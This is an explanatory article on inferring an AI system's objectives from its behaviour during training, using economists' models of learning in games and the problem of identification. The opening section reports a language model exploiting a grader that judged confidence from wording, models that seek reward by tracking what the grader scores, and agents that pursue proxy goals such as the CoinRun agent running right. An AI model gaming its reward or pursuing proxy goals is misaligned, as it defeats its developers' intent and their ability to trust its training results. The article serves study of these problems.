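# Inferring an AI system's objectives from how it behaves during training

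## Objectives, rewards and learning rules

Developers train an AI model in many small steps and save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. The sequence of checkpoints from a training run, or of the behaviours they show, is called a trajectory. Researchers study checkpoints partly to find out what the finished model will aim at. This is hard to infer from a checkpoint saved mid-training, because its behaviour depends on its aims, its beliefs about its situation and how far the training has got.

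Economists ran into the same difficulty with people. When volunteers play a game a hundred times, their moves change. A player who drifts slowly towards the better option may care little about the prize, may expect something odd from the opponent, or may just learn slowly. To tell these explanations apart, economists wrote down explicit learning rules, which are procedures for changing behaviour in response to experience, and asked what data would distinguish them. Machine-learning researchers have since faced the same problem with artificial agents, and more recently with language models.

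### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model", which developers then refine in a second stage called post-training. In some post-training, developers train the model to imitate the answers in a set of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

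In each round of training, the model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A grader then gives each answer a score, called the training reward. The grader may be a program that checks the result against a known solution, or a second model that applies a written rubric or predicts what people would prefer. An update then changes the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

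*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) explains how GRPO, a widely used version of this update, calculates each answer's advantage. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. For example, if the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and score 1 and six are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

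Developers repeat this on a large scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run that generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. During the run, the company tested checkpoints on problems it had kept out of the training data. A checkpoint from 79% of the way through solved 35% of one set of software-engineering tasks, and the final checkpoint solved 41%.

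### Three things called an objective

The word "objective" can mean the training reward, the goal the designers intended, or the goal the model has learned. These three often differ.

A grader computes the training reward as a number, but usually no grader can compute how well a model meets its designers' intent. For example, Reflection AI wanted its model to put safety and its identity as an AI assistant first, accuracy and instruction-following second, and helpfulness third. To train for such priorities, a company needs a substitute that a grader can compute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this substitute a proxy reward and contrasts it with a "ground truth" reward that would define the intended objective exactly. Training maximises the proxy reward in the hope that the ground truth reward will rise with it.

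Beam's developers wanted the model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. Their first reward ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, declining to answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The grader judged confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. So the company kept the same goal but switched to a simpler reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under those scores, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above one half.

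A model's own objective, which nobody writes down, is what its behaviour is directed at and what would keep guiding it if its beliefs or circumstances changed. A model that earns reward for correct answers might aim at correctness, at the user's approval, or at the score itself. These aims earn the same training reward as long as they lead to the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" when a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

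### The agent that ran right

The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it.

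Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward matched exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent had learned a different objective that had earned the same reward in every training level.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent pursued the coin at all. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, by bumping into it. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so their agents may have been weakly drawn to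 it.

The agent could have learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level, since both would look the same. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". But the critic, a component of the same system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different stand-ins for the coin.

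Agents went for the coin far more reliably when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) have since built the same kind of failure into a small language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions under label B. The experiment shows that good results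 in training do not guarantee good results elsewhere, but it does not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary training, because the researchers planted the two characters.

An agent might behave so erratically outside the situations it was trained for that it makes no sense to speak of its objective there. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unlike its training goal. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. These are toy agents with one kind of network, but their preferences were consistent enough that it makes sense to speak of their objectives outside the training situations.

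### Identification

Economists have exact terms for the problem with the coin. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) starts from a model, meaning all the assumptions about how the data came about, and whatever one could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with both. Two values or explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. In the intermediate case, set identification, the data rule out some values but leave several possible.

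The textbook example is supply and demand. Each recorded price and quantity marks a point where the supply curve crosses the demand curve, and many such points may not be enough to determine the slope of either. Collecting more records may not help, but a change that shifts only one curve does. If buyers' incomes rise while sellers' costs stay the same, the crossing point moves along the supply curve and traces it out.

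In the coin example, likewise, "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour in the training levels. Adding more levels of that kind would not distinguish the two goals, but moving the coin does. Langosco and colleagues compare their result to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The problem is that several reward functions often fit the same behaviour.

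Lewbel also insists that identification always needs a model, even in a clean experiment. A small calculation shows that this matters more than it may seem.

### One checkpoint, three explanations

A learner chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. Its log-odds of choosing A are the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B. Zero means an even split, and a positive number favours A. Suppose that the learner follows this rule:

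log-odds of A after *n* updates = initial tilt + speed × payoff gap × *n*

The tilt is how far the system leans towards A before training starts. The payoff gap is how much more reward A gives than B, and the speed is how strongly each update responds to that gap. Economists' models of learning in games, such as experience-weighted attraction (EWA), are related to this rule but more complex.

A researcher examines one checkpoint, saved after 100 updates, and finds that it chooses A 73% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore ln(73/27), or about 1. This gives one equation with three unknowns, which very different learners satisfy.

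| Learner | Initial tilt | Speed | Payoff gap | Chooses A at update 0 | At update 100 | At update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner, large gap | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Fast learner, small gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Tilted from the start | 1 | any | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Observing a million more choices from the same checkpoint would only make the 73% estimate more precise. If the learner chooses A 88% of the time at a second checkpoint, update 200, then an initial preference for A can't be the whole explanation. But the slow learner and the fast learner choose A equally often at update 200 and at every other update, because the rule depends only on the product of speed and gap. More checkpoints can test whether the log-odds rise in a straight line, but they can't determine speed and gap separately. They do show the sign of the product, which, if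 speed is positive, shows which option has the higher reward.

The researcher has to know the speed to work out the size of the gap. If other runs with the same training recipe show that the speed is 0.01, the gap must be 1. Even with a known speed, a single checkpoint is not enough to determine the gap, because a tilt of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 would fit as well as a tilt of 0 and a gap of 1. A researcher who controls the payoffs can also distinguish the slow learner from the fast one by changing a payoff. If the researcher adds 1 to the payoff of A after update 100, then by update 200 the slow learner chooses A about 95% of the time, while the fast learner chooses it almost always.

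Reflection AI did something close to this on real training runs. Before reinforcement learning began, the company measured how common a behaviour was and how much better it scored than the alternatives. It fitted a single learning constant on one completed run and reused it across 318 runs. Predicted and actual reward gains had a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the starting model's best result in several tries. The company's equation for behaviours has an extra factor that slows the change when a behaviour is very rare or nearly universal, so the log-odds follow a curve. The constant and the score advantage still appear in the equation only as a product.

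The learning rule a researcher assumes can also change the conclusion. Under the straight-line rule above, a learner with no payoff gap stays at 73% forever. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under a different but equally plausible rule, if two strategies earn the same top reward and a third earns less, whichever of the two started out more likely keeps becoming more likely relative to the other. A researcher who assumed the straight-line rule would mistake that rise for evidence of a payoff gap.

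In language-model training, the payoff that drives the updates is the training reward, which the developers wrote themselves. Solving the equation completely would give them only the learning rule and that reward, not what the model aims at. A behaviour can also become more common without itself being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait that had no effect on the reward spread because it tended to accompany something that did.

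A system's behaviour throughout training can be as ambiguous about its objectives as its behaviour at the end. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) simulates three runs that begin with the same low success rate but different mixtures of good and bad motives. By construction, both kinds of motive produce the same actions on the training tasks, and the three learning curves on those tasks are indistinguishable throughout. Only the run that started with more of the good motive behaves well on new tasks.

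What can we learn from an AI system's behavior during training that we can't learn from the finished model, and does it concern the training reward, the designers' intent, or the model's own objective?

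## Two ways of learning in games, and a model that contains both

In a typical experiment on learning in games, volunteers play the same game for ten to a hundred rounds, and the experimenters pay them according to their results. After each round, a player knows what the chosen action paid and can often work out the forgone payoff, which is what another action would have paid. Economists in the 1990s compared two main families of learning rules. In choice reinforcement, players learn only from the payoffs they receive, while in belief learning they give forgone payoffs equal weight.

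### Choice reinforcement

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, gave each simulated player a number, called a propensity, for every available action. In each round, the player chooses an action with probability equal to that action's propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities. The player then adds the payoff to the chosen action's propensity and leaves the others unchanged.

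Suppose two actions, A and B, both start with a propensity of 5. A player who chooses A and earns 4 then has propensities of 9 and 5, so the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 64%. For a more experienced player with propensities of 50 and 50, the same payoff raises the chance of A only to 52%. Learning is therefore fast at first and slower later, as psychologists have long observed in people and animals. The rule also fits the "law of effect", a finding from 1898 that choices with good outcomes tend to be repeated.

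The player only has to observe their own payoff and remember one number per action. They don't need to know the opponent's payoffs or moves, or even that there is an opponent. Roth and Erev wanted a rule this simple because their volunteers often couldn't observe more than their own payoffs. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the other player rejects, both get nothing, and the proposer doesn't find out which offers would have succeeded.

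The ultimatum game also shows how easily a learning rule can be mistaken for a preference. If both players care only about money, standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost anything, so the proposer will demand nearly everything. But when volunteers played the game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, the most common first demand in every country was half. After ten rounds it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but it had risen to 60% in Israel, and demands in Japan clustered at 55% and 60%. A natural conclusion is that the players valued fairness.

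Roth and Erev's simulated players had no preference for fairness, yet they also stayed far from the theoretical prediction for a very long time. When the simulations started from the behaviour seen in each country, they diverged much as the real groups had. The size of the payoffs helps explain why. A player who accepts 1 out of 10 adds only 1 to the propensity to accept such offers, so that habit builds slowly. A proposer adds nothing to the propensity to demand 9 when that demand is rejected, but adds 6 to the propensity to demand 6 when that demand is accepted. Proposers therefore tend to give up large demands before the other side has learned to accept them. The simulations show that the pattern can arise without a concern for fairness, but they don't rule out that the volunteers had one.

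The same rule gave quite different results in a market game, where several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object. Both the simulations and the volunteers moved quickly to the predicted outcome, in which the seller gets nearly all the gains.

Roth and Erev also tried additions to the basic rule. In one, each payoff slightly strengthens actions similar to the chosen one, which keeps the player experimenting. In another, all propensities shrink by 0.1% each round. This forgetting stops them from growing without limit, so new payoffs always keep some influence.

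### Belief learning

A belief learner keeps track of the opponent's moves. In fictitious play, the oldest version, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and uses those frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next move. The player then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose left or right. In the version used in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001), one player wins 4 if the choices match and the other wins 4 if they differ. If the opponent has chosen right in six of ten rounds, the player who wants to match expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from right and 1.6 from left, so chooses right.

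Fictitious play gives the first round as much weight as the latest one, which is a poor idea if the opponent is also learning. In weighted fictitious play, the player multiplies the old counts by a number between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 and the opponent has played right, left and left. Those moves have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the player estimates a 14% chance that the opponent will play right next, compared with 33% under plain fictitious play. With a multiplier of 0, only the opponent's last move counts.

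In both versions, the player switches completely to an action as soon as its expected payoff overtakes the other's. Real players are less consistent. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a stochastic form of fictitious play, in which the player usually chooses the action with the higher expected payoff but sometimes chooses the other. The closer the two expected payoffs are, the closer the player comes to choosing each action equally often.

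Belief learning requires more information than choice reinforcement. The player has to see what the opponent did and know the payoffs for every combination of moves, but only has to remember one running count for each of the opponent's moves. Roth and Erev excluded fictitious play because, in the ultimatum game, a proposer would need to know how the other player would have answered offers that nobody made. They also avoided models with separate beliefs for each player, because they could not tell from their data what players initially believed.

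### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two approaches in a model known as EWA. Each action has an attraction, A, which plays the same role as a propensity. Each player also has an experience weight, N, which measures how much past experience counts against the next observation. After round *t*, the experience weight becomes

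N(*t*) = ρ × N(*t*−1) + 1

and the attraction of each action becomes

A(*t*) = [φ × N(*t*−1) × A(*t*−1) + weight × payoff] / N(*t*)

Here "payoff" is what the action paid in that round, or would have paid. The weight is 1 for the action that the player chose and δ for every other action. In the version that economists usually fit, a logit rule then turns attractions into choices:

chance of an action = exp(λ × its attraction) / sum of exp(λ × attraction) over all actions

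With two actions, the log-odds of choosing the first are λ times the difference between their attractions. The four Greek letters have the following meanings:

- δ (delta) is the weight on forgone payoffs. At 0 the player ignores them, and at 1 they count in full.
- φ (phi) is the share of past attraction that survives each round. A low value means that the player forgets quickly, or deliberately discards old information because the situation is changing.
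- ρ (rho) is the share of past experience that survives in N. It controls whether attractions add up over time or behave like averages.
- λ (lambda) is the player's sensitivity to attractions. At 0 every choice is random, and at high values the player almost always takes the action with the highest attraction.

The parameter ρ affects how large attractions can grow. Suppose that φ is 0.9 and a player chooses the same action in every round, receiving a payoff of 4 each time. If ρ is 0, N stays at 1 and the attraction builds up towards 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If ρ is also 0.9, the attraction settles at 4, the average payoff. Since choices depend on differences between attractions, a player whose attractions build up can become fixed on one action much more firmly than a player whose attractions settle at the average.

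To get choice reinforcement, set δ and ρ to 0 and start N at 1. N then stays at 1 forever, and the update for the chosen action becomes

A(*t*) = φ × A(*t*−1) + payoff

Every other action keeps a share φ of its old attraction. This is Roth and Erev's update with forgetting, but the logit rule differs from their choice rule because it depends on the differences between attractions, while theirs depends on the ratios between propensities.

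For belief learning, set δ to 1 and ρ equal to φ. The update for every action, chosen or not, becomes

A(*t*) = [φ × N(*t*−1) × A(*t*−1) + payoff] / [φ × N(*t*−1) + 1]

To see why this amounts to weighted fictitious play, let N be the total of the player's weighted counts of the opponent's moves, and let A be an action's expected payoff given those counts. When the opponent moves again, the player multiplies the old counts by φ and adds 1 for the new move, so the total becomes φN + 1. The new expected payoff is φN × A plus the action's payoff against the latest move, all divided by φN + 1, which is the equation above. The match is exact if the initial attractions are also expected payoffs under some initial belief.

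A player could therefore behave exactly like a belief learner without holding any beliefs about the opponent, because crediting each action with the payoff it would have earned produces the same choice probabilities. A researcher who sees only the choices cannot tell which process produced them, so an estimate of δ = 1 does not establish that the player is predicting the opponent.

### One round, three learners

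Suppose a player has attractions of zero for two actions, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The player chooses one and receives a payoff of 4, when the other would have given 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, N stays at 1 and λ is 0.5.

| Learner | δ | Attraction of the chosen action | Attraction of the other action | Chance of repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reinforcement | 0 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
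| Half weight on forgone payoffs | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 62% |
| Full weight on forgone payoffs | 1 | 4 | 6 | 27% |

The same experience makes the first two learners more likely to repeat their choice and the third less likely. The effect reverses when δ passes two-thirds, the value at which the forgone payoff of 6 counts for exactly 4. In full belief learning N would grow, but this would divide both attractions in the last row by the same number, so the other action would still be ahead.

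All three learners face the same payoffs, and all of them would earn more from the other action if the opponent kept making the same move. The first learner drifts towards the lower-paying action because it has never tried the better one and so has given it no credit. A researcher who saw only this drift might think that the learner preferred the lower-paying action.

Reinforcement learning on a language model resembles choice reinforcement because the grader scores only answers the model wrote. But choice reinforcement strengthens any action with a positive payoff, whereas GRPO, the update described earlier, makes an answer with a positive score less likely if the average score in its group was higher. Writing several answers to the same prompt gives the training process some information about alternatives, but none about answers the model never produces.

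### Fitting the model to people

Researchers cannot observe attractions, so they estimate the parameters from choices, usually by maximum likelihood. They pick trial values for δ, φ, ρ, λ and the starting conditions, then feed each player's history into the equations, which give the probability of the choice the player made in each round. Multiplying these probabilities across all rounds and players gives the likelihood of the data under the trial values. A computer then searches for the values that maximize this likelihood.

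For example, if one set of values gives three observed choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the likelihood is their product, 0.336. Random guessing between two actions would give 0.125. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small to handle conveniently.

Erev and Roth (1998) fitted their models by simulating the entire course of play and measuring the squared difference between the simulated and observed choice frequencies. This method tests whether a model can reproduce a whole learning curve, whereas maximum likelihood tests whether it can predict the next choice given everything that has happened so far.

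Ichimura and Bracht compared the methods on simulated data from choice-reinforcement learners whose parameters they had set. Maximum likelihood estimated forgetting and sensitivity more precisely, but it estimated the initial preference between actions poorly when there was only one pair of players. In one case, the true initial preference was 0 on the log-odds scale, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 225 after 50 rounds and still 76 after 500. Extra rounds helped little because the effect of the starting point fades as players learn.

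Five pairs playing 40 rounds each gave a clearly better estimate of the initial preference than one pair playing 200, although both produced the same number of choices. By analogy, a researcher who wants to know what an AI system was inclined to do before training may learn more from the early stages of several runs than from one long run.

### What Camerer and Ho found

Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to three sets of experiments. The first consisted of constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, from *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997). Volunteers chose among four or six actions over 40 rounds. The second was a coordination game in which each player chose an effort level and did best by staying close to the group's median. The third was the "beauty contest", in which players chose numbers and whoever came closest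 to a fixed fraction of the average won.

A model always fits existing data at least as well as its own special cases, so a good fit alone would have been weak evidence for EWA. Camerer and Ho therefore estimated the parameters on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. EWA generally beat both special cases, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. In the working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1997), choice reinforcement often fitted the first part of the data better than belief learning but predicted the held-out part worse.

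The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so players gave forgone payoffs about half the weight of received ones. The estimates of φ were around 0.8 to 1. At 0.8, about 11% of an old attraction's weight remains after ten rounds, and at 1 all of it does. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0, where attractions accumulate, up to the value of φ, where they average.

These numbers vary from game to game. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, plotted estimates from 20 data sets and found them scattered across the possible values. Many still clustered near a form of choice reinforcement that averages past payoffs, and these typically came from games in which theory predicts that players will randomise. Camerer, Ho and Chong also estimated models on 70% of the players in each of seven games and predicted the choices of the remaining 30%. In a patent-race game, EWA and a version of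 choice reinforcement each predicted 65% of choices correctly, compared with 53% for weighted fictitious play. In a coordination game, weighted fictitious play predicted 82% correctly, EWA 79% and choice reinforcement 74%. A rule estimated in one game may therefore predict learning poorly in another.

A single experiment can support different readings. Mookherjee and Sopher concluded that their players learned by weighting each action by its past average payoff, which is closer to choice reinforcement than to belief learning. Camerer and Ho, however, found that belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. Fitting procedures can also fail to recover the rule that generated the data.

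### The payoffs were known

All of these estimates depend on knowing the payoffs, which stand for what the player wants in the equations. Researchers took the payoffs from the experimenters' tables rather than estimating them. Camerer and colleagues describe control over payoffs as one of the main advantages of laboratory experiments, but the experimenters control only the money. If a player also cares about fairness or about beating the opponent, the payoffs in the equations are wrong, and the estimates of the learning rule may be wrong too.

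Some of the confusion would be impossible to remove. Doubling all the payoffs and initial attractions while halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether a player cares a lot about money or just responds sharply to small differences. The earlier example had the same problem with speed and payoff gap, because only their product mattered.

More data can reveal other differences. In the round above, the player with δ = 0.5 gave the other action an attraction of 3. A player with δ = 1 who valued that action at only 3 would have had the same attractions and the same 62% chance of repeating the choice. If both players try the other action in the next round, the opponent repeats its move, and neither player forgets anything, the first player's attractions become 6 for the original action and 9 for the other, while the second player's become 8 and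 6. The first player then leans towards the other action and the second towards the original one, so a researcher who wants to estimate payoffs and the learning rule together needs to see players try both actions.

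## Why learning rules are hard to tell apart

Even if a researcher knows exactly what the players want, so that the payoffs in the equations are right, the players' choices may not show how they learn. Economists discovered this when they simulated players with known learning rules and found that the standard methods often couldn't recover those rules. Different rules can change behaviour in similar ways, experiments are short, researchers often treat different people as if they all learned identically, and choices provide little evidence of how players learn once their behaviour has settled.

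### Different rules, similar motion

Choice reinforcement and belief learning start from very different ideas, but Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that on average they move behaviour in much the same way. Hopkins compared stochastic fictitious play with a form of choice reinforcement that includes some experimentation. In both, the expected change in the chance *x* of choosing an action has the form

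change in *x* = speed × [*x* × (payoff − average payoff) + perturbation]

Here "payoff" is the action's current expected payoff, and "average payoff" is the mean across actions, weighted by the chance of choosing each one. Without the perturbation, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which types that do better than average become more common. Because *x* multiplies the payoff difference, a rare action spreads slowly even if its payoff is high. The perturbation comes from experimentation or random choice and keeps the chance of choosing each action away from 0 and 1.

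An example shows how choice reinforcement produces this equation. A player has a propensity of 50 for action A, which has a payoff of 4, and 50 for action B, which has a payoff of 6, so the player is equally likely to choose either. Choosing A lowers the chance of B to 48.1% and choosing B raises it to 52.8%, so on average it rises to about 50.5%. The equation gives about the same increase. The speed is 1 divided by the total of the propensities, or 1/100, the current chance of B is 0.5, and B's payoff is 1 more than the average of 5. The change is therefore 1/100 × 0.5 × 1, or half a percentage point.

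A belief learner credits both actions in every round, so it never takes a step towards A in this example. It still moves in the same direction on average, at a speed of λ/N, where λ is the sensitivity and N is the experience weight.

The two rules can settle at the same choice frequency. A belief learner with a λ of 0.2 that remembers everything equally well will settle at choosing B about 60% of the time, and so will a choice-reinforcement learner that credits 24% of each payoff to the action it did not choose. Starting from an even split, the belief learner moves toward that rate roughly twice as fast once both have some experience. Hopkins found that speed is the main identifiable difference between the two models in general, and that stochastic fictitious play is faster. But speed is weak evidence when the researcher also has to estimate the parameters that control it. For example, a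 larger initial experience weight would slow the belief learner's early learning.

Other learning rules lead to the same equation. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, studied players who add up the payoffs of each action and favour the actions with the highest totals. If the players use a logit rule to choose actions from these totals, their behaviour follows the replicator equation without any perturbation. With two actions and fixed payoffs, the log-odds then rise linearly, as in the example of the three learners at a single checkpoint.

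Looking at individual reactions as well as the average curve makes the two kinds of learner easier to tell apart, because a single round can move them in opposite directions. Averaging over many rounds or players hides this difference.

### Too few rounds

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated experiments with players who followed known rules, then tested whether four econometric methods could identify those rules from the players' individual choices. All four had difficulty. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe the error rates in such tests as "exceedingly high" in both directions, meaning that the tests often reject the true rule and often fail to reject a false one.

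*Estimating learning models from experimental data* (Cabrales and García-Fontes, 2000) shows how large the estimation errors can be. Cabrales and García-Fontes simulated 14 players who learned by EWA and estimated three parameters for each. They repeated this 200 times, with 30 rounds of play and then with 1,000. The table shows average maximum-likelihood estimates for two of the players. One played a coordination game, and the other played a game that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out actions that are worse than another action whatever the opponent does.

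| Player | Parameter | True value | Estimate, 30 rounds | Estimate, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | φ (memory) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| | δ (forgone payoffs) | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | λ (sensitivity) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Solvable game | φ (memory) | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| | δ (forgone payoffs) | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| | λ (sensitivity) | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.47 |

With 30 rounds, a researcher would wrongly conclude both that the second player forgot almost everything and that it was close to a pure belief learner. These averages also leave out the cases in which the computer found no best-fitting values. After 30 rounds, that happened in 65 of the 200 simulations for the first player and 165 for the second. The reported margins of error were also too narrow. The true value of the first player's φ fell outside the margin 22% of the time, when it should have done so about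 5% of the time.

The estimates of λ tend to be too high. Cabrales and García-Fontes explain why with the simple case of a player whose true log-odds of choosing the better action are 1, which means choosing it 73% of the time. If the player chooses it in seven of ten rounds, the estimated log-odds are 0.85, which is close to the true value. Nine of ten gives 2.2, and ten of ten gives infinity. The overestimates are larger than the underestimates because researchers rule out negative sensitivity, which limits how low an estimate can go. Errors in λ also cause errors in φ, since a player with high sensitivity and a short memory can look much like one with low sensitivity and a long memory. The product of λ and φ showed no large systematic error.

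Some parameters are hard to recover because they have little effect on behaviour. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated EWA players in two bidding tasks. The first was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The second was the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a person states a price and a random draw determines whether they trade and at what price. After 50 rounds with identical random draws, players with very different parameters often had statistically indistinguishable choice probabilities. In the second task, for most settings of the remaining parameter, this was true even when one player ignored forgone payoffs and the other counted them in full.

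James and Reagle then kept the parameters fixed and changed the random draws. For most parameter settings in the second task, the resulting choice probabilities differed in all 999 trials, according to a standard statistical test. The random draws had affected the players more than their learning rules had.

The same players show how a learning rule can look like a preference. People tend to bid too high in both tasks, which suggests they dislike risk in the auction but like it in the other procedure. James and Reagle found in earlier simulations that players with long memories who ignore forgone payoffs also overbid in both. A researcher could therefore explain the overbidding without supposing that people's attitude to risk changes between tasks.

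Longer experiments would help with some of these problems. Cabrales and García-Fontes found that 50 or 100 rounds were not much better than 30, and that estimates only began to look reasonable at around 500. Few volunteers would pay attention for that long. Ichimura and Bracht recommend recruiting more players for shorter sessions instead. In their simulations, with 40 rounds and enough pairs of players, maximum likelihood recovered all three parameters of a choice-reinforcement model well. But their simulated players all had the same parameters, unlike real players.

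### Different learners treated as one

Researchers often pool the players in an experiment, fitting a single set of parameters to all of them. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that if players differ, pooling can severely bias the results towards choice reinforcement. The bias affects both comparisons of which rule fits better and estimates of how much weight each kind of learning has in a combined model such as EWA.

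Imagine two belief learners who have seen the same opponent make the same moves. Both started from an even split between their actions, and experience has moved them towards action A. The fast learner now chooses A 90% of the time, and the slow learner 60%. Suppose these chances stay roughly constant over the next few rounds. Neither player's next choice depends on their own last choice.

A researcher who pools the two learners' data, however, will see players who seem to repeat what they have just done. When a player has just chosen A, there is a 60% chance that it was the fast learner, so the chance that the same player chooses A again is 78%. When a player has just chosen B, it was probably the slow learner, and the chance of A in the next round is only 66%. The pattern becomes stronger over longer runs. After five As in a row, the chance of another A is 87%, but after five Bs in a row,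 the chance of an A is 60%. A player's past choices only help the researcher guess which learner it is, but the pattern looks just like a habit that grows with use, as choice reinforcement predicts.

A pooled EWA model gives every player the same parameters, so it can't explain the pattern through differences between people, but it can through a low δ, which gives the chosen action more credit than the alternatives.

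Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cite this problem, Salmon's findings, and a lack of space as reasons why their review of learning in games, *Learning and Equilibrium*, leaves out much of the work that fits learning rules to experimental data.

Fitting each player separately would avoid the bias, but 30 rounds per player are too few. A few years before Wilcox's paper, Cabrales and García-Fontes proposed a compromise: assume that each player's parameters are drawn at random from some distribution, and estimate that distribution instead of the individual values. In their test, one parameter varied between players, and each simulated data set contained ten sessions of 30 rounds. The average estimates were almost exactly right, but the estimates of how the parameter varied were imprecise, and the computer found no solution in 62 of 200 cases.

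This test assumed the correct shape for the distribution, which a researcher would not normally know. Cabrales and García-Fontes warn that even a mildly wrong shape can cause serious errors. Wilcox, however, found that estimators of this type greatly reduce the bias towards choice reinforcement even when their assumptions are wrong.

The method also needs repeated observations of the same players. If each person plays only once and 73% choose A, everyone may have a 73% chance of choosing A, or 40% of people may choose at random while the rest each have an 88% chance of choosing A. Recruiting more people who each play once will never distinguish these explanations.

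Correcting for differences between people does not always change the conclusion. Bland's *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, a chapter of an online textbook, reanalysed data from *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), in which people played a version of rock-paper-scissors for 80 rounds. The pooled estimate of δ was 0.007. When Bland let the parameters vary between people, the average δ rose to 0.07, which still means players almost ignored forgone payoffs. Part of the rise may come from the second analysis's starting assumptions, which favoured values of δ near 0.5.

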